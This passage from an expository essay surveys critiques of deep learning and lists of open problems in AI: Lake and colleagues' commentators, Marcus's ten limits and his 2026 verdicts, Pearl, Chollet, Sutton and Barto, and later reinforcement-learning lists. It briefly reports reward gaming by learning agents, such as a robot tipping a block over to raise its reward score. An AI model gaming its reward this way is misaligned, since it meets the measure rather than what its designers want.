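The suggestion about learning from other people had the most direct experimental support, since written instructions nearly doubled the average score in Tessler's Frostbite experiment. Jennifer Clegg and Kathleen Corriveau added that culture affects even the early ingredients. Children in the United States, China and Iran all come to understand that someone can hold a false belief, but at different ages. Lake and colleagues regarded such differences as variations on a shared core.

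The anthropologist Daniel Moerman argued that nobody should build a human-like machine. He listed things that such a machine should be able to do, including catching a trout, changing a nappy and having a preference between Scotch and bourbon.

Lake and colleagues did not deny that most of these abilities matter. They chose ingredients that appear early in childhood, that deep learning largely lacked, and that they thought engineers could implement within a few years. An ability's absence from their list is therefore weak evidence that they thought AI could do without it, since they may not have known how to start building it.

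### Theories or fragments

Some commentators doubted that people's models are as complete as the article suggested. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford noted that people think they understand how a fridge works until someone asks them to explain it. They compared human knowledge to case law, in which each decision draws on earlier cases but no single consistent theory connects them.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus agreed that people need rich models but objected to the physics engine as an account of how people reason. Anyone can predict that small animals carried in a closed steel box will stay inside, without knowing how the animals move or even what they are, but a simulation would need those details. A simulation would also correctly predict how a gyroscope behaves, although gyroscopes mystify most people.

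Lake and colleagues replied that the mental engine is only approximate, and that even a shallow idea of how a fridge works may be a small causal model. This answers part of the objection, since a rough simulation can explain some human mistakes. But the simulation still has to start from a particular arrangement of animals in the box, and the prediction doesn't seem to depend on one.

### Innate or learned

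Lake and colleagues said they were "agnostic" about whether people are born with the ingredients or learn them. For their purposes, it was enough that people have them by the time they start a new task. But engineers can hardly avoid choosing whether to build the ingredients in or let a system learn them, and that choice produced the sharpest disagreement.

Matthew Botvinick and 18 colleagues at DeepMind accepted the list as a set of goals, but wanted machines to learn their own models with as little human design as possible. They argued that researchers know roughly what to build in for physics and psychology, which are mature sciences, but that nobody has a comparable theory of human dialogue, Japanese cooking or ice skating. They also asked why knowledge that a programmer installs should count for more than knowledge that a network gains from extra training, since the programmer had to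 learn it too. One of DeepMind's networks could produce plausible new versions of a character after seeing it once. The same design also worked on pictures of faces, which Lake's program, with its built-in strokes, could not handle.

DeepMind's researchers also wanted to build in some general assumptions, such as the one already built into image-recognition networks that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. They also described networks that trained slowly on many tasks and could then learn a new one from a few examples, in some cases by storing information without changing their weights.

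Steven Hansen, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, including James McClelland, a leading figure in neural-network models of the mind since the 1980s, went further. They argued that explicit symbols and rules handle context badly, and that recent progress in vision and translation had come from avoiding them. They said evolution might explain some innate knowledge but could hardly have prepared people for writing, a recent invention. They proposed training networks on many related tasks, including following written instructions, using a teacher's comments and explaining their own behaviour. Developers now train language models in much the same way.

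The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and the computer scientist Joseph Blass took the opposite view. They concluded that systems shaped by enormous amounts of data cannot explain how learning begins in any animal, and they wanted models that start with an infant's core knowledge. Some animals can keep track of a hidden object the first time they encounter one, even when experimenters controlled what they saw as they grew up. Most animals also have to get some things right the first time, such as avoiding a predator. But this evidence is about animals and children, so it doesn't show that a machine couldn't acquire the same knowledge in a different way.

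In their reply, Lake and colleagues recommended building in only a few ingredients, each backed by strong evidence. They pointed out that DeepMind had done something similar by giving AlphaGo hand-designed information, such as how many stones a move would capture. They also said the ingredients did not have to be symbolic. In the preprint's overview, they had described human models as "often symbolic and relational" and concluded that the brain probably could not rely only on the gradual adjustments that train neural networks. They dropped that passage from the overview in the journal version.

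Lake and colleagues were still less neutral than the word "agnostic" suggests. Some researchers hoped that much more data, richer tasks and more computing power would be enough. Lake and colleagues thought this was worth trying, but warned that building the ingredients from scratch by adjusting the weights of a fixed network might be unfeasible "regardless of how much training data are available". In their reply, they wrote that genuine intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and compositionality were unlikely to emerge this way from a fairly generic network, and that producing them might require a much more computationally demanding search through different network designs, similar to evolution. Hansen and colleagues expected general-purpose learning to be enough, though they too thought it would take a long time.

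## Gary Marcus's ten limits of deep learning

Marcus shared Lake and colleagues' doubts about generic neural networks but put them more bluntly. On 2 January 2018 he published ten "challenges" for deep learning, partly for business readers who might be expecting too much of it. Nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far", so he was mostly describing the networks of the day and left open whether they could improve. He claimed much more in his general explanation of why networks fail on cases unlike their training examples.

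### Hunger for data and weak transfer

Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately say whether they have one, whether their best friend has one, and that their parents probably no longer do. Marcus thought intelligence depends on this kind of algebra-like reasoning, in which the definition "*x* is *y*'s sister and 10 < age(*x*) < 21" works for any two people. In a 1999 experiment by Marcus and three colleagues, even seven-month-old infants learned an abstract rule from two minutes of unlabelled examples.

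He also thought that what networks learned was shallow and transferred badly. A widely shared video of DeepMind's Atari program playing Breakout claimed that after 240 minutes of training the program "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best way to win. Researchers at Vicarious tested a later, more efficient DeepMind system on slightly altered versions of the game, and the system failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such programs learned only responses that worked in the situations they had trained on, and had no concept of a wall or a paddle.

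His evidence from language had the clearest numbers. In the SQuAD test, a program reads a passage and highlights the words that answer a question. One program correctly picked out John Elway as the winning quarterback of Super Bowl XXXIII. Robin Jia and Percy Liang (2017) then added a sentence to the end of the passage, stating that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had worn number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". This irrelevant sentence made the program answer incorrectly. Across sixteen models, similar distractors cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%. The drop shows that much of the 75% came from matching similar words, but 36% doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary text, because Jia and Liang designed the sentences to mislead.

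### Structure, inference, knowledge and cause

Four of the limits concern what a network can represent. The first is hierarchical structure. For example, in a sentence about a teenager's record flight around the world, the clause "who previously crossed the Atlantic" may identify the teenager. Marcus thought language networks treated a sentence as a flat string of words and had to rely on poor substitutes for grammar, such as a word's position. His main evidence came from experiments by Lake and Marco Baroni (2017), in which networks translated simple commands into sequences of actions. The networks did well on commands similar to those in training but failed "spectacularly" when they had to recombine familiar parts systematically. Marcus expected the same trouble in planning and motor control, though his evidence there was indirect.

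Poor handling of structure also limits what a system can infer from text. A system that confuses "John promised Mary to leave" with "John promised to leave Mary" can't work out who is leaving whom. This weakness didn't show up on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, because the answers always appeared in the passage. Systems did far worse when they had to combine several sentences or supply information the text left out, as people do when they infer a character's intentions from indirect dialogue.

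The next limit is that researchers rarely gave networks any prior knowledge. PhysNet, Facebook's network for judging towers of blocks, didn't have Newton's laws built in, so it had to approximate them from pixels. Marcus partly blamed a culture of competitions that supply all the data for a problem, whereas no training set covers how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. He also included common-sense questions, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning, which weakens this item as evidence of what the method can't do.

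The last of the four is telling causes from correlations. A network can easily learn that children's height and vocabulary rise together. It has more difficulty representing the reason, which is that both increase with age and neither causes the other.

### Networks as engineering

The remaining limits concern whether people can build on deep learning and rely on it. A network's designers can identify one of its millions of numbers only by its place in the network, whereas a programmer can give a variable a name like "last_character_typed". This makes it hard to explain why a network made a particular medical diagnosis or financial trade. Marcus was less sure of this limit than of the others, and wrote that its long-run importance "remains unclear".

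Deep learning also relies on the world staying much the same, which is true of the rules of Go but not of politics or economics. Marcus's example was Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu from people's searches and did well at first, but missed the peak of the 2013 season. Flu Trends was not a deep network, however. The problem affects nearly any method that learns from past data, as Belle and Marcus (2026) acknowledge in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

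Marcus thought deep learning's answers often could not be trusted, even within a stable field. Image networks had mistaken yellow and black stripes for a school bus, a parking sign covered in stickers for a full refrigerator, and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Researchers had known since 2013 how easy it was to fool networks this way, but had found no robust solution.

Marcus's tenth limit, that deep learning is hard to engineer with, follows from the others. Aircraft designers build engines from parts whose performance they can guarantee. Léon Bottou, a machine-learning researcher whom Marcus cites, pointed out that machine learning offers no comparable guarantees, so a component that works today may fail when another system starts sending it unfamiliar data.

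### Interpolation and extrapolation

Marcus traced several of these problems to networks' inability to extrapolate, or extend a rule to cases outside the range of the examples they have seen. He called that range the training space. Within it, networks interpolate, meaning they fill in answers between examples.

Marcus had first tested this in 1997 with the simplest rule he could find, *f*(*x*) = *x*. The network received a number in binary and had to return the same number. He trained it on even numbers only. It copied the even numbers it had seen and some that it hadn't, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, it would answer 14. Adding units or layers did not help.

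The reason lies in how back-propagation adjusts weights. For a connection that carries the input *x*, the change is

Δ*w* = *ηδx*

where *δ* is the error signal passed back to that connection and *η* sets the size of each step. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so *x* was always 0 for the last digit. The weights on that input therefore never changed, and the output unit for the last digit simply learned to stay off. When the network received 1111, which is 15, it answered 1110.

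The experiment is weaker evidence against deep learning than it seems, because the even numbers used in training fit two rules equally well: "copy the number" and "copy every digit but the last, then write 0". People choose the first because they bring an idea of sameness to the task, so the experiment shows that a network needs some such assumption beyond the training data. Marcus accepted that convolution, the standard design for image networks, already supplied one for objects that move across a picture. He objected that each such fix covers one kind of case and that nobody had a general one.

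A second difficulty is that the argument leaves open how large a training space can become. Marcus wrote that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". If so, every increase in data brings some problems into the training space, and whether a network will fail at a given task depends on how close the task is to its training data. That closeness is hard to measure for a model trained on much of the internet. Marcus has kept to the argument, later telling Communications of the ACM that large language models are extremely good at approximating how people use language, but that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

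Only some of the ten limits depend on this argument about extrapolation. Marcus connected it to deep learning's need for large amounts of data, the ease of fooling networks, and their difficulty with open-ended inference and transfer. Lack of transparency is a separate limit, because a network could extrapolate perfectly and still be impossible to inspect.

### Adding symbols

Marcus concluded that deep learning needed other techniques alongside it. He mainly proposed a hybrid in which networks handle perception and symbolic programs handle inference and abstraction. A symbolic equation such as *F* = *ma* gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including values no one has tried, whereas his networks could not extend *f*(*x*) = *x* to new values in this way. He admitted that purely symbolic systems had often been brittle, but pointed out that their designers had far less data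 and computing power. He also wanted researchers to learn more from psychology and to set harder tests, such as answering questions about any video or building IKEA shelves from the instructions.

Even if networks lack variables and need them, the argument for a hybrid doesn't show that engineers must add them by hand, since a large enough network might learn to carry out similar operations. Marcus considered one way this might happen. LeCun and others were training networks to predict the next frame of a film, which needs no human labels because the prediction can be checked against the actual frame. Marcus thought the approach was useful but would still leave "data hungry systems that lack explicit variables", with no advance towards open-ended inference. Developers train large language models on the same principle, using words instead of frames.

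### The replies of 2018

Deep-learning researchers answered within days. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, called the article disappointing in a post reproduced in TNW's *That's not how any of this works*, and complained that Marcus barely addressed the method's achievements. Marcus had described deep learning as a way of mapping inputs to outputs, but Dietterich replied that networks also learn representations. A translation network, for example, reads a whole sentence, represents it in memory and then generates the translation, and it "works better than anything GOFAI ever produced" (GOFAI, "good old-fashioned AI", is a nickname for symbolic AI). This fairly answered the item on hierarchy, because translating well takes some grasp of sentence structure, but it did not address the failures outside the training space.

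LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, agreed with Dietterich and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, the kind that needs labelled examples. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), LeCun said the number of valuable recommendations in the paper was "exactly zero". The charge of confusion was partly unfair, since Marcus had discussed learning without labels and explained why he thought it was not enough. But he had also said that deep learning, as mainly used, was a technique for classifying patterns, and he had mentioned networks that generate new material, as large language models do, only in a footnote.

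Marcus's answer to LeCun, in the magazine Nautilus, was mostly about his own record. He said he had praised LeCun's work on convolution, had given deep learning credit since 2012 and had never proposed abandoning it. He also rejected the idea that he should keep quiet because he didn't design algorithms himself, arguing that science needs critics.

Despite their quarrel, the two sides saw many of the same problems. The Society of Petroleum Engineers reported that at a large machine-learning conference in December 2019, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, described a new generation of networks that would handle compositionality, causal structure and data unlike the training examples. These problems overlap heavily with Marcus's list, but Bengio wanted to solve them within deep learning.

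### Judea Pearl and François Chollet

Two other critics were making related arguments at about the same time. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on reasoning with probabilities and causes. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he distinguished three levels of question:

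- Association, written *P*(*y* | *x*): what does seeing *x* suggest about *y*?
- Intervention, written *P*(*y* | do(*x*)): what will happen to *y* if someone brings *x* about?
- Counterfactuals: given what did happen, what would have happened if *x* had been different?

Marcus's example of height and vocabulary shows how the first two differ. Imagine a school with equal numbers of five-year-olds and ten-year-olds. One in ten of the younger children is tall and one in ten has a large vocabulary, while for the older children both figures are nine in ten. Within each age group, height and vocabulary are unrelated. Of all the tall children, 82% have a large vocabulary, compared with 18% of the short ones. But if a drug made every child tall, only 50% would have a large vocabulary, the same as before. The calculation averages over age, *z*:

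*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *P*(*z*) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5

To choose this formula, someone has to know that age affects both height and vocabulary. Pearl represented such knowledge as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Several different diagrams would fit the figures for height, vocabulary and age, so collecting more figures of the same kind can't show which is right. Pearl therefore thought that systems that only fit patterns in data were confined to the first level. He named seven tasks that needed a causal model, including removing the influence of a hidden common cause, answering counterfactual questions and coping with missing data. He said deep learning had produced machines with impressive abilities "but no intelligence" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Deep learning has given us machines with truly impressive abilities*).

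Chollet was a Google engineer and the creator of Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks. In his 2017 textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he distinguished local generalisation, to cases close to the training data, from the extreme generalisation people are capable of. A network learning to launch a rocket to the moon would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, while engineers need only a few because they can work out the path from a model of the physics.

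In 2019 Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. On this definition, a high score at Go or Atari is weak evidence of intelligence by itself, since designers can obtain one with enough training or built-in knowledge. He published ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, to test learning from a few examples. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) supported his own view by quoting Chollet's that AI systems still had "stark limitations".

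Marcus, Pearl and Chollet all thought that fitting patterns to data was not enough, and each wanted to add something more explicit. Marcus wanted symbols, Pearl wanted causal diagrams, and Chollet wanted small programs that a system writes for itself. Their agreement is not fully independent. Marcus opened his paper with a remark by Chollet about diminishing returns, thanked Chollet for comments on a draft, and cited Pearl on causation.

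Marcus, Pearl and Chollet differed most on what unlimited data would achieve. Marcus thought unlimited data might leave little need for anything else. Pearl's argument implies that a system could observe forever and still not know what would happen if it intervened, unless it also had a causal model or ran experiments. Chollet's definition allows that enough data could give a system any particular skill, but he would not call the system intelligent if it needed fresh training for every new task. A model that did nearly everything people do, after training on nearly everything they have written, would therefore be strong evidence against Pearl's view, weaker evidence against Marcus's and hardly any against Chollet's. The latest version of Chollet's textbook still makes this argument. Its chapter *Future of AI* compares a trained model to a database that stays fixed once training ends and so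 adapts poorly to change.

### Marcus's verdicts in 2026

In his 2026 writings, Marcus repeats most of the ten limits without reviewing them one by one, and he does not say that any has been overcome. In a paper published that March, he and the computer scientist Vaishak Belle list six weaknesses of purely neural models, which cover most of the original list.

| Limit in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
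|---|---|
| Hunger for data | Unmet: networks still need large amounts of data (Belle and Marcus) |
| Weak transfer | Unmet: "persistent weaknesses" in generalisation (Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*) |
| Hierarchical structure | Unmet (Belle and Marcus) |
| Open-ended inference from text | No separate verdict, but language models usually lack the common sense to turn word problems into calculations (Belle and Marcus) |
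| Transparency | Unmet: networks are still black boxes (Belle and Marcus) |
| Prior knowledge | Unmet: expert knowledge and common sense are still hard to add (Belle and Marcus) |
| Cause and correlation | Unmet (Belle and Marcus) |
| Assumption of a stable world | Unmet: no general solution (Belle and Marcus) |
| Trustworthiness | Unmet for many uses (Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*) |
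| Difficulty of engineering | No separate verdict, but networks still offer no guarantees (Belle and Marcus) |

The support for these verdicts is uneven. Belle and Marcus cite nothing later than 2022 for their six weaknesses, so that part is poor evidence about the models of 2026. Elsewhere they cite newer work, including a 2025 Apple study of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Language models solved it with a few discs but failed with more. According to Marcus, a follow-up at Tufts University found that a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time on a three-block version, against 34% for the best purely neural robot-control model. The hybrid also succeeded 78% of the time on a four-block version that was new to it, which the neural models could not complete. Marcus conceded that its designers had built it for this kind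 of problem.

Marcus has conceded a little on trustworthiness. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on 13 November, he complained that language models were unreliable and poor at following instructions, but allowed that "there is an argument that things are improving". Nine days later he called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced with Anthropic's model Claude, "truly, genuinely amazing". He denied that it showed general intelligence, arguing that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that the proof relied on Lean, a symbolic program for checking proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics.

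Marcus does regard his remedy, combining neural and symbolic methods, as vindicated. When the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked, he found a 3,167-line component made up largely of ordinary if-then rules. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he called the agent the biggest advance since language models and credited its success to this combination. He said that the first of four steps he had proposed in 2020 had now been taken, but that better use of knowledge, reasoning and world models (internal representations that let a system predict what will happen) was still to come.

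Whether this vindicates Marcus depends on what counts as a hybrid. In 2018 he wanted operations on variables inside the network. In Claude Code and the Riemann proof, the symbolic parts are mostly outside the large neural network, as tools and checks. A mathematician who uses a proof checker also relies on a symbolic program, but that doesn't mean the mathematician can't reason. Belle and Marcus mention a related dispute over whether connecting a model to a Python interpreter makes it neurosymbolic in the same sense as building in a logical solver, and say that they "gloss over the point". If any network with access to a computer counts as a hybrid, the claim that deep learning needs symbols becomes very hard to refute, because almost every useful model in 2026 has such access.

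## Six unfinished problems named by reinforcement-learning researchers

Marcus wanted to add symbols to learning systems. In a list published the same year, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto looked for what was missing in learning itself. The list is in the last chapter of their textbook and has six issues, which they called guesses. Sutton and Barto had helped to found modern reinforcement learning and later shared the 2024 Turing Award for it.

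Sutton and Barto assumed in their list that everything else in the book would work out, so they left out some work they knew was unfinished. The most important omission is planning on several time scales, for which they used a method called options.

### Planning with options

A person may have to decide which muscles to twitch to grasp a cup, which flight to take to a distant city and which job would lead to a satisfying life. People don't plan a flight by choosing each muscle movement. In reinforcement learning, an option is a course of action that can last for many steps. It consists of a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a termination function, which sets the chance of stopping in each situation. A single action is an option that always stops after one step.

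To plan with an option, an agent needs to predict the reward it will collect along the way and where it will end up. Reinforcement learners usually count later rewards for less, multiplying them by a number *γ* for each step of delay. For an option *ω* that starts in situation *s* and lasts *τ* steps, the two predictions are:

*r*(*s*, *ω*) = E[*R*₁ + *γR*₂ + … + *γ*^(*τ*−1)*R*_*τ*]

*p*(*s′* | *s*, *ω*) = Σₖ *γ*ᵏ Pr(*ω* stops in *s′* after *k* steps)

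Suppose a robot is three steps from its charger, each step costs one point, and *γ* is 0.9. For the option "go to the charger", the reward part is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and the second part is 0.9³ = 0.729. If being at the charger is worth 10 points, the option is worth −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58 points. Working backwards one step at a time gives the same answer but takes three calculations instead of one. The saving would be much larger on a journey of a million steps.

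Sutton and Barto also regarded hierarchical planning, which means planning in large steps and then breaking them down, as a gap, though it isn't one of the six issues. They thought each part of this method was natural, but that making all the parts work together was "quite challenging and beyond the current state of the art".

### Learning without overwriting

Sutton and Barto wanted an agent to learn from each experience as it happens. Deep networks were bad at this because new learning tended to replace old learning, a problem called catastrophic interference.

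A very simple learner can show how this happens. Suppose a delivery robot predicts how many minutes it will take to cross a room using two weights, *a* for any room and *b* for carpet. It predicts *a* + *b* for a carpeted room and *a* for a bare one. Carpeted rooms take 10 minutes and bare rooms take 2. After each trip, the robot applies the same rule as Marcus's network, Δ*w* = *ηδx*, where *η* is 0.5, *δ* is the actual time minus the predicted time, and *x* is 1 if the weight applies to that room and 0 otherwise.

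| Training so far | *a* | *b* | Prediction for carpet | Prediction for bare floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One carpeted room | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Then many bare rooms | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Then both kinds in turn, many times | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Training on the bare rooms lowers *a* to 2 but doesn't change *b*, because its input is 0 there. The prediction for carpet drops from 10 minutes to 7, although nothing about carpets has changed. The last row shows that two weights are enough to predict both kinds of room correctly, so the robot forgot because of the order of its training, not because it lacked capacity. In a deep network, many tasks share most of the weights, so the forgetting can be much worse.

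The usual remedy is to store old experiences in a "replay buffer" and mix them with new ones, as in the table's last row. The deep Q-network learned Atari games this way. Sutton and Barto considered this a workaround. The robot also needs somewhere to store its old trips, and if someone removes the carpet, the robot will learn something false from them. Sutton and Barto saw no reason why deep learning could not overcome the limitation, but said that nobody had yet devised the algorithms.

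### Better features and learned models

The second issue is finding features, or ways of describing a situation, that make later learning faster. If carpet affects a robot's speed, battery use and noise, a robot that has learned to detect carpet while learning about one of these effects can learn about the other two faster. This is close to what Lake and colleagues called learning to learn. The problem dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Sutton and Barto admitted that it might have no solution, but thought it just as likely that the time for solving it had not yet come. In a footnote they said they were "unconvinced" by claims that deep learning had already solved it.

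The third problem is planning with a model that the agent has learned. AlphaGo Zero could look ahead because its designers had given it the rules of Go, but a household robot has no such rules. Sutton's Dyna system from the early 1990s learned a model and planned with it, but stored the model as a table, which needs more than a million rows for a world with only 20 yes-or-no facts.

Replacing the table with a neural network would not be enough. The agent also has to learn which consequences to include in the model, because a model full of trivial ones can make planning almost useless. McCarthy, working with logic, had met the same difficulty when he asked how a machine could tell which facts about barometers and janitors were relevant.

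### Choosing tasks and being curious

Sutton and Barto's fourth issue was that engineers normally decide what a system should learn. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner learns to predict whether its battery will run out before it gets back to the charger, but a person chose that question. They wanted agents to choose their own questions and subtasks, and to build harder ones out of those already mastered.

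Curiosity, the fifth issue, would guide behaviour when there is little outside reward to pursue. An agent could reward itself for learning progress, measured by how fast its predictions improve. Rewarding surprise is simpler, but the agent could get stuck watching static on an untuned television, which is always surprising. An agent rewarded for progress would soon lose interest in static because its predictions would never improve. Sutton and Barto expected the resulting behaviour to resemble play. Oudeyer had proposed much the same thing in his commentary on Lake and colleagues.

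### Safety outside the simulator

The sixth problem is making it acceptably safe to let learning agents act in the physical world. One danger is that the reward may not capture what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto illustrated this with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood. The other danger is that an agent learning by trial and error will make mistakes during training. Sutton and Barto hoped to adapt methods from control engineering, where designers of aircraft controllers rely on careful models, extensive testing and mathematical guarantees.

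Training in a simulator avoids much of the danger, but simulators are least accurate when outcomes depend on how people behave, as in education and health care. Sutton and Barto therefore thought agents would eventually have to learn in the real world, and they called safety one of the most pressing areas for research. Neither McCarthy nor Lake and colleagues listed a similar problem.

### A list without knowledge

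Lake and colleagues wanted machines to start with some understanding of objects and people, and McCarthy wanted a database of common sense. None of Sutton and Barto's six issues is a kind of knowledge, and their list doesn't mention language either. This is partly because a textbook on learning methods naturally ends with open problems about learning methods, but Sutton also had a reason of principle, which he set out a year later, in March 2019, in a short essay about 70 years of AI research.

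In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that building human knowledge into AI helps at first but eventually holds it back. He drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Many researchers had tried to program an understanding of chess, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Twenty years later, search combined with learning by self-play succeeded in Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge.

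Sutton attributed this to computing power getting steadily cheaper. Within a single project, the available power is nearly fixed, so adding knowledge looks like the best way to improve. Over a longer period, methods that can use much more computation, which he named as search and learning, overtake those that rely on added knowledge. He advised researchers to stop building in even simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetry, and to build in only the means of discovering them. This advice conflicts directly with the position of Lake and colleagues, whose two "start-up software" abilities concern objects and agents.

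The textbook is less strict. Sutton and Barto expected designers to combine learned predictions with built-in reflexes. For example, a self-driving car could learn to predict collisions and have a built-in reflex to brake whenever it predicts one. They also described how to give a learner an initial guess at which situations are valuable.

### Where the essay is weakest

Plentiful computing power helps only if a system can turn it into learning. A Go program can do this by playing itself millions of times. In other settings, experience is often scarce, and better processors don't make it easier to get.

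Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, reported that even simple simulated robots needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn a task. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that each step takes an hour or even months on some real systems. At one step an hour, 100,000 steps take more than 11 years and 10 million take over 1,100. A faster computer would not shorten the wait, but correct built-in knowledge could. Irpan wrote that a fully general method needs "tons of samples to learn things that could have been hardcoded".

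Sutton had a possible answer. An agent with a good model of its world can practise inside the model and so turn computation into experience. But planning with learned models was third on his own list of unsolved issues, so outside games the lesson partly depended on solving it. An agent could also learn from records of people's experience, as large language models do. Such knowledge is still learned, so the scarcity of experience is a stronger objection to learning everything from an agent's own trials than to Sutton's advice against programming knowledge by hand.

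The essay also doesn't clearly separate method from knowledge. Sutton acknowledged that modern vision networks still have convolution and certain invariances built in. Convolution assumes that moving an object doesn't change it, which is a very general fact about the world. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted that general methods had kept winning but asked where they would stop winning.

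### Two other lists from the same school

Irpan and Dulac-Arnold's team, who all worked at Google's AI laboratories, wrote lists that show whether Sutton and Barto's was typical. Irpan wrote that when people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

Irpan's first complaint was the amount of experience needed. The best Atari program of the time took 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach human level on a typical game. Rewards were also hard to design. Researchers who wanted a robot to lift a red block rewarded it according to the height of the block's bottom face, and the robot learned to tip the block over. Other systems settled into bad habits. One simulated runner, for example, moved forward lying on its back. Two programs that had learned laser tag against each other did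 badly against opponents from a training run that differed only in its random starting point. Even on the simple task of balancing a pendulum, three of Irpan's ten runs failed, although all ten used the same settings.

Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors were thinking of systems such as the cooling plant of a data centre. They listed nine challenges:

- learning from fixed records of past operation
- learning on the live system from few samples
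- handling many continuous measurements and controls
- respecting safety limits
- coping with hidden or changing conditions, such as a pump that wears out
- pursuing vague or conflicting goals
- explaining decisions to operators
- responding in real time
- dealing with delays

| Sutton and Barto's issue | Irpan | Dulac-Arnold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning without forgetting | Not a separate complaint | In part: learning on a live, changing system, but not forgetting |
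| Features that help later learning | Yes: skills did not carry over to new settings | No |
| Planning with learned models | As a promising remedy that is hard to achieve | As a promising remedy |
| Choosing one's own tasks | No | No |
| Curiosity | Yes, as exploration: existing methods helped only sometimes | No |
| Safety | In part: rewards that lead to unwanted behaviour | Yes: safety limits and unclear goals |

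The lists overlap modestly. Both Irpan and Dulac-Arnold's team wanted to make reinforcement learning usable, while Sutton and Barto were thinking about an agent that keeps learning throughout a long life. Forgetting and self-chosen tasks matter much more to such an agent than to a controller for a cooling plant. Dulac-Arnold's team listed learning from fixed records first, which is nearly the opposite of learning from experience as it happens.

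None of the three lists names a particular kind of knowledge about the world, so this seems typical of the school. Its members agreed less on whether systems should start from nothing. Irpan thought good prior assumptions could greatly reduce learning time, and hoped systems would acquire them by practising on many related tasks.

About two years after Irpan's essay, Chen Tessler wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new methods had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised, including the need for so much experience. Dulac-Arnold's team, however, had already found plenty of research on individual challenges but little on meeting all nine together. In a follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues built a set of simulated control tasks to measure how each challenge affected leading algorithms.

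### What Sutton kept

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve steps for the next five to ten years. Four of the six problems are recognisable in these steps, which start with continual learning, move on to finding new features, and later add planning with a learned model and subtasks that the agent sets itself.

The plan also describes how these abilities would fit together. A robot might identify "at the charger" as a useful feature of its situation and make reaching the charger a subtask. Solving the subtask would give it an option, and it would then learn a model of that option to use in planning. In the next step, an architecture called Oak, the agent would keep checking which features, options and models were useful and replace the rest.

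The steps leave out almost everything about curiosity and safety. Step nine has "exploration" in its title, but its description covers the order in which a planner should consider situations. No step deals with safety. On that subject, Sutton and colleagues said only that any powerful technology can be abused and that they were convinced more far-sighted intelligence would be good for the world overall.

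They also wanted an agent to learn in the same way at every moment, with no special training period. Large language models do most of their learning before release, and by September 2025 Sutton was calling them a dead end. According to Dwarkesh's summary in *Richard Sutton*, he believed that no amount of scaling would let them learn on the job, so a new architecture would make them obsolete. Sutton objected to their dependence on human data, although many people see them as proof of the bitter lesson because they owe so much to computation. In an interview with 金 (*重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, 2026), he said that the field's focus on human data had made the past eight years somewhat disappointing.

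In July 2026, Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quoted him as saying that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. He had become more confident about the first of the six issues. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considered catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm.

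Curiosity came up again when Sutton told 金 that a baby drops a toy once it has nothing more to learn from it, and that an agent able to measure its own learning progress could use that progress as an internal reward. On safety, he said that sharing knowledge openly would reduce the risk of people misusing AI. The 2018 issue was instead about harm from the agent's own behaviour.

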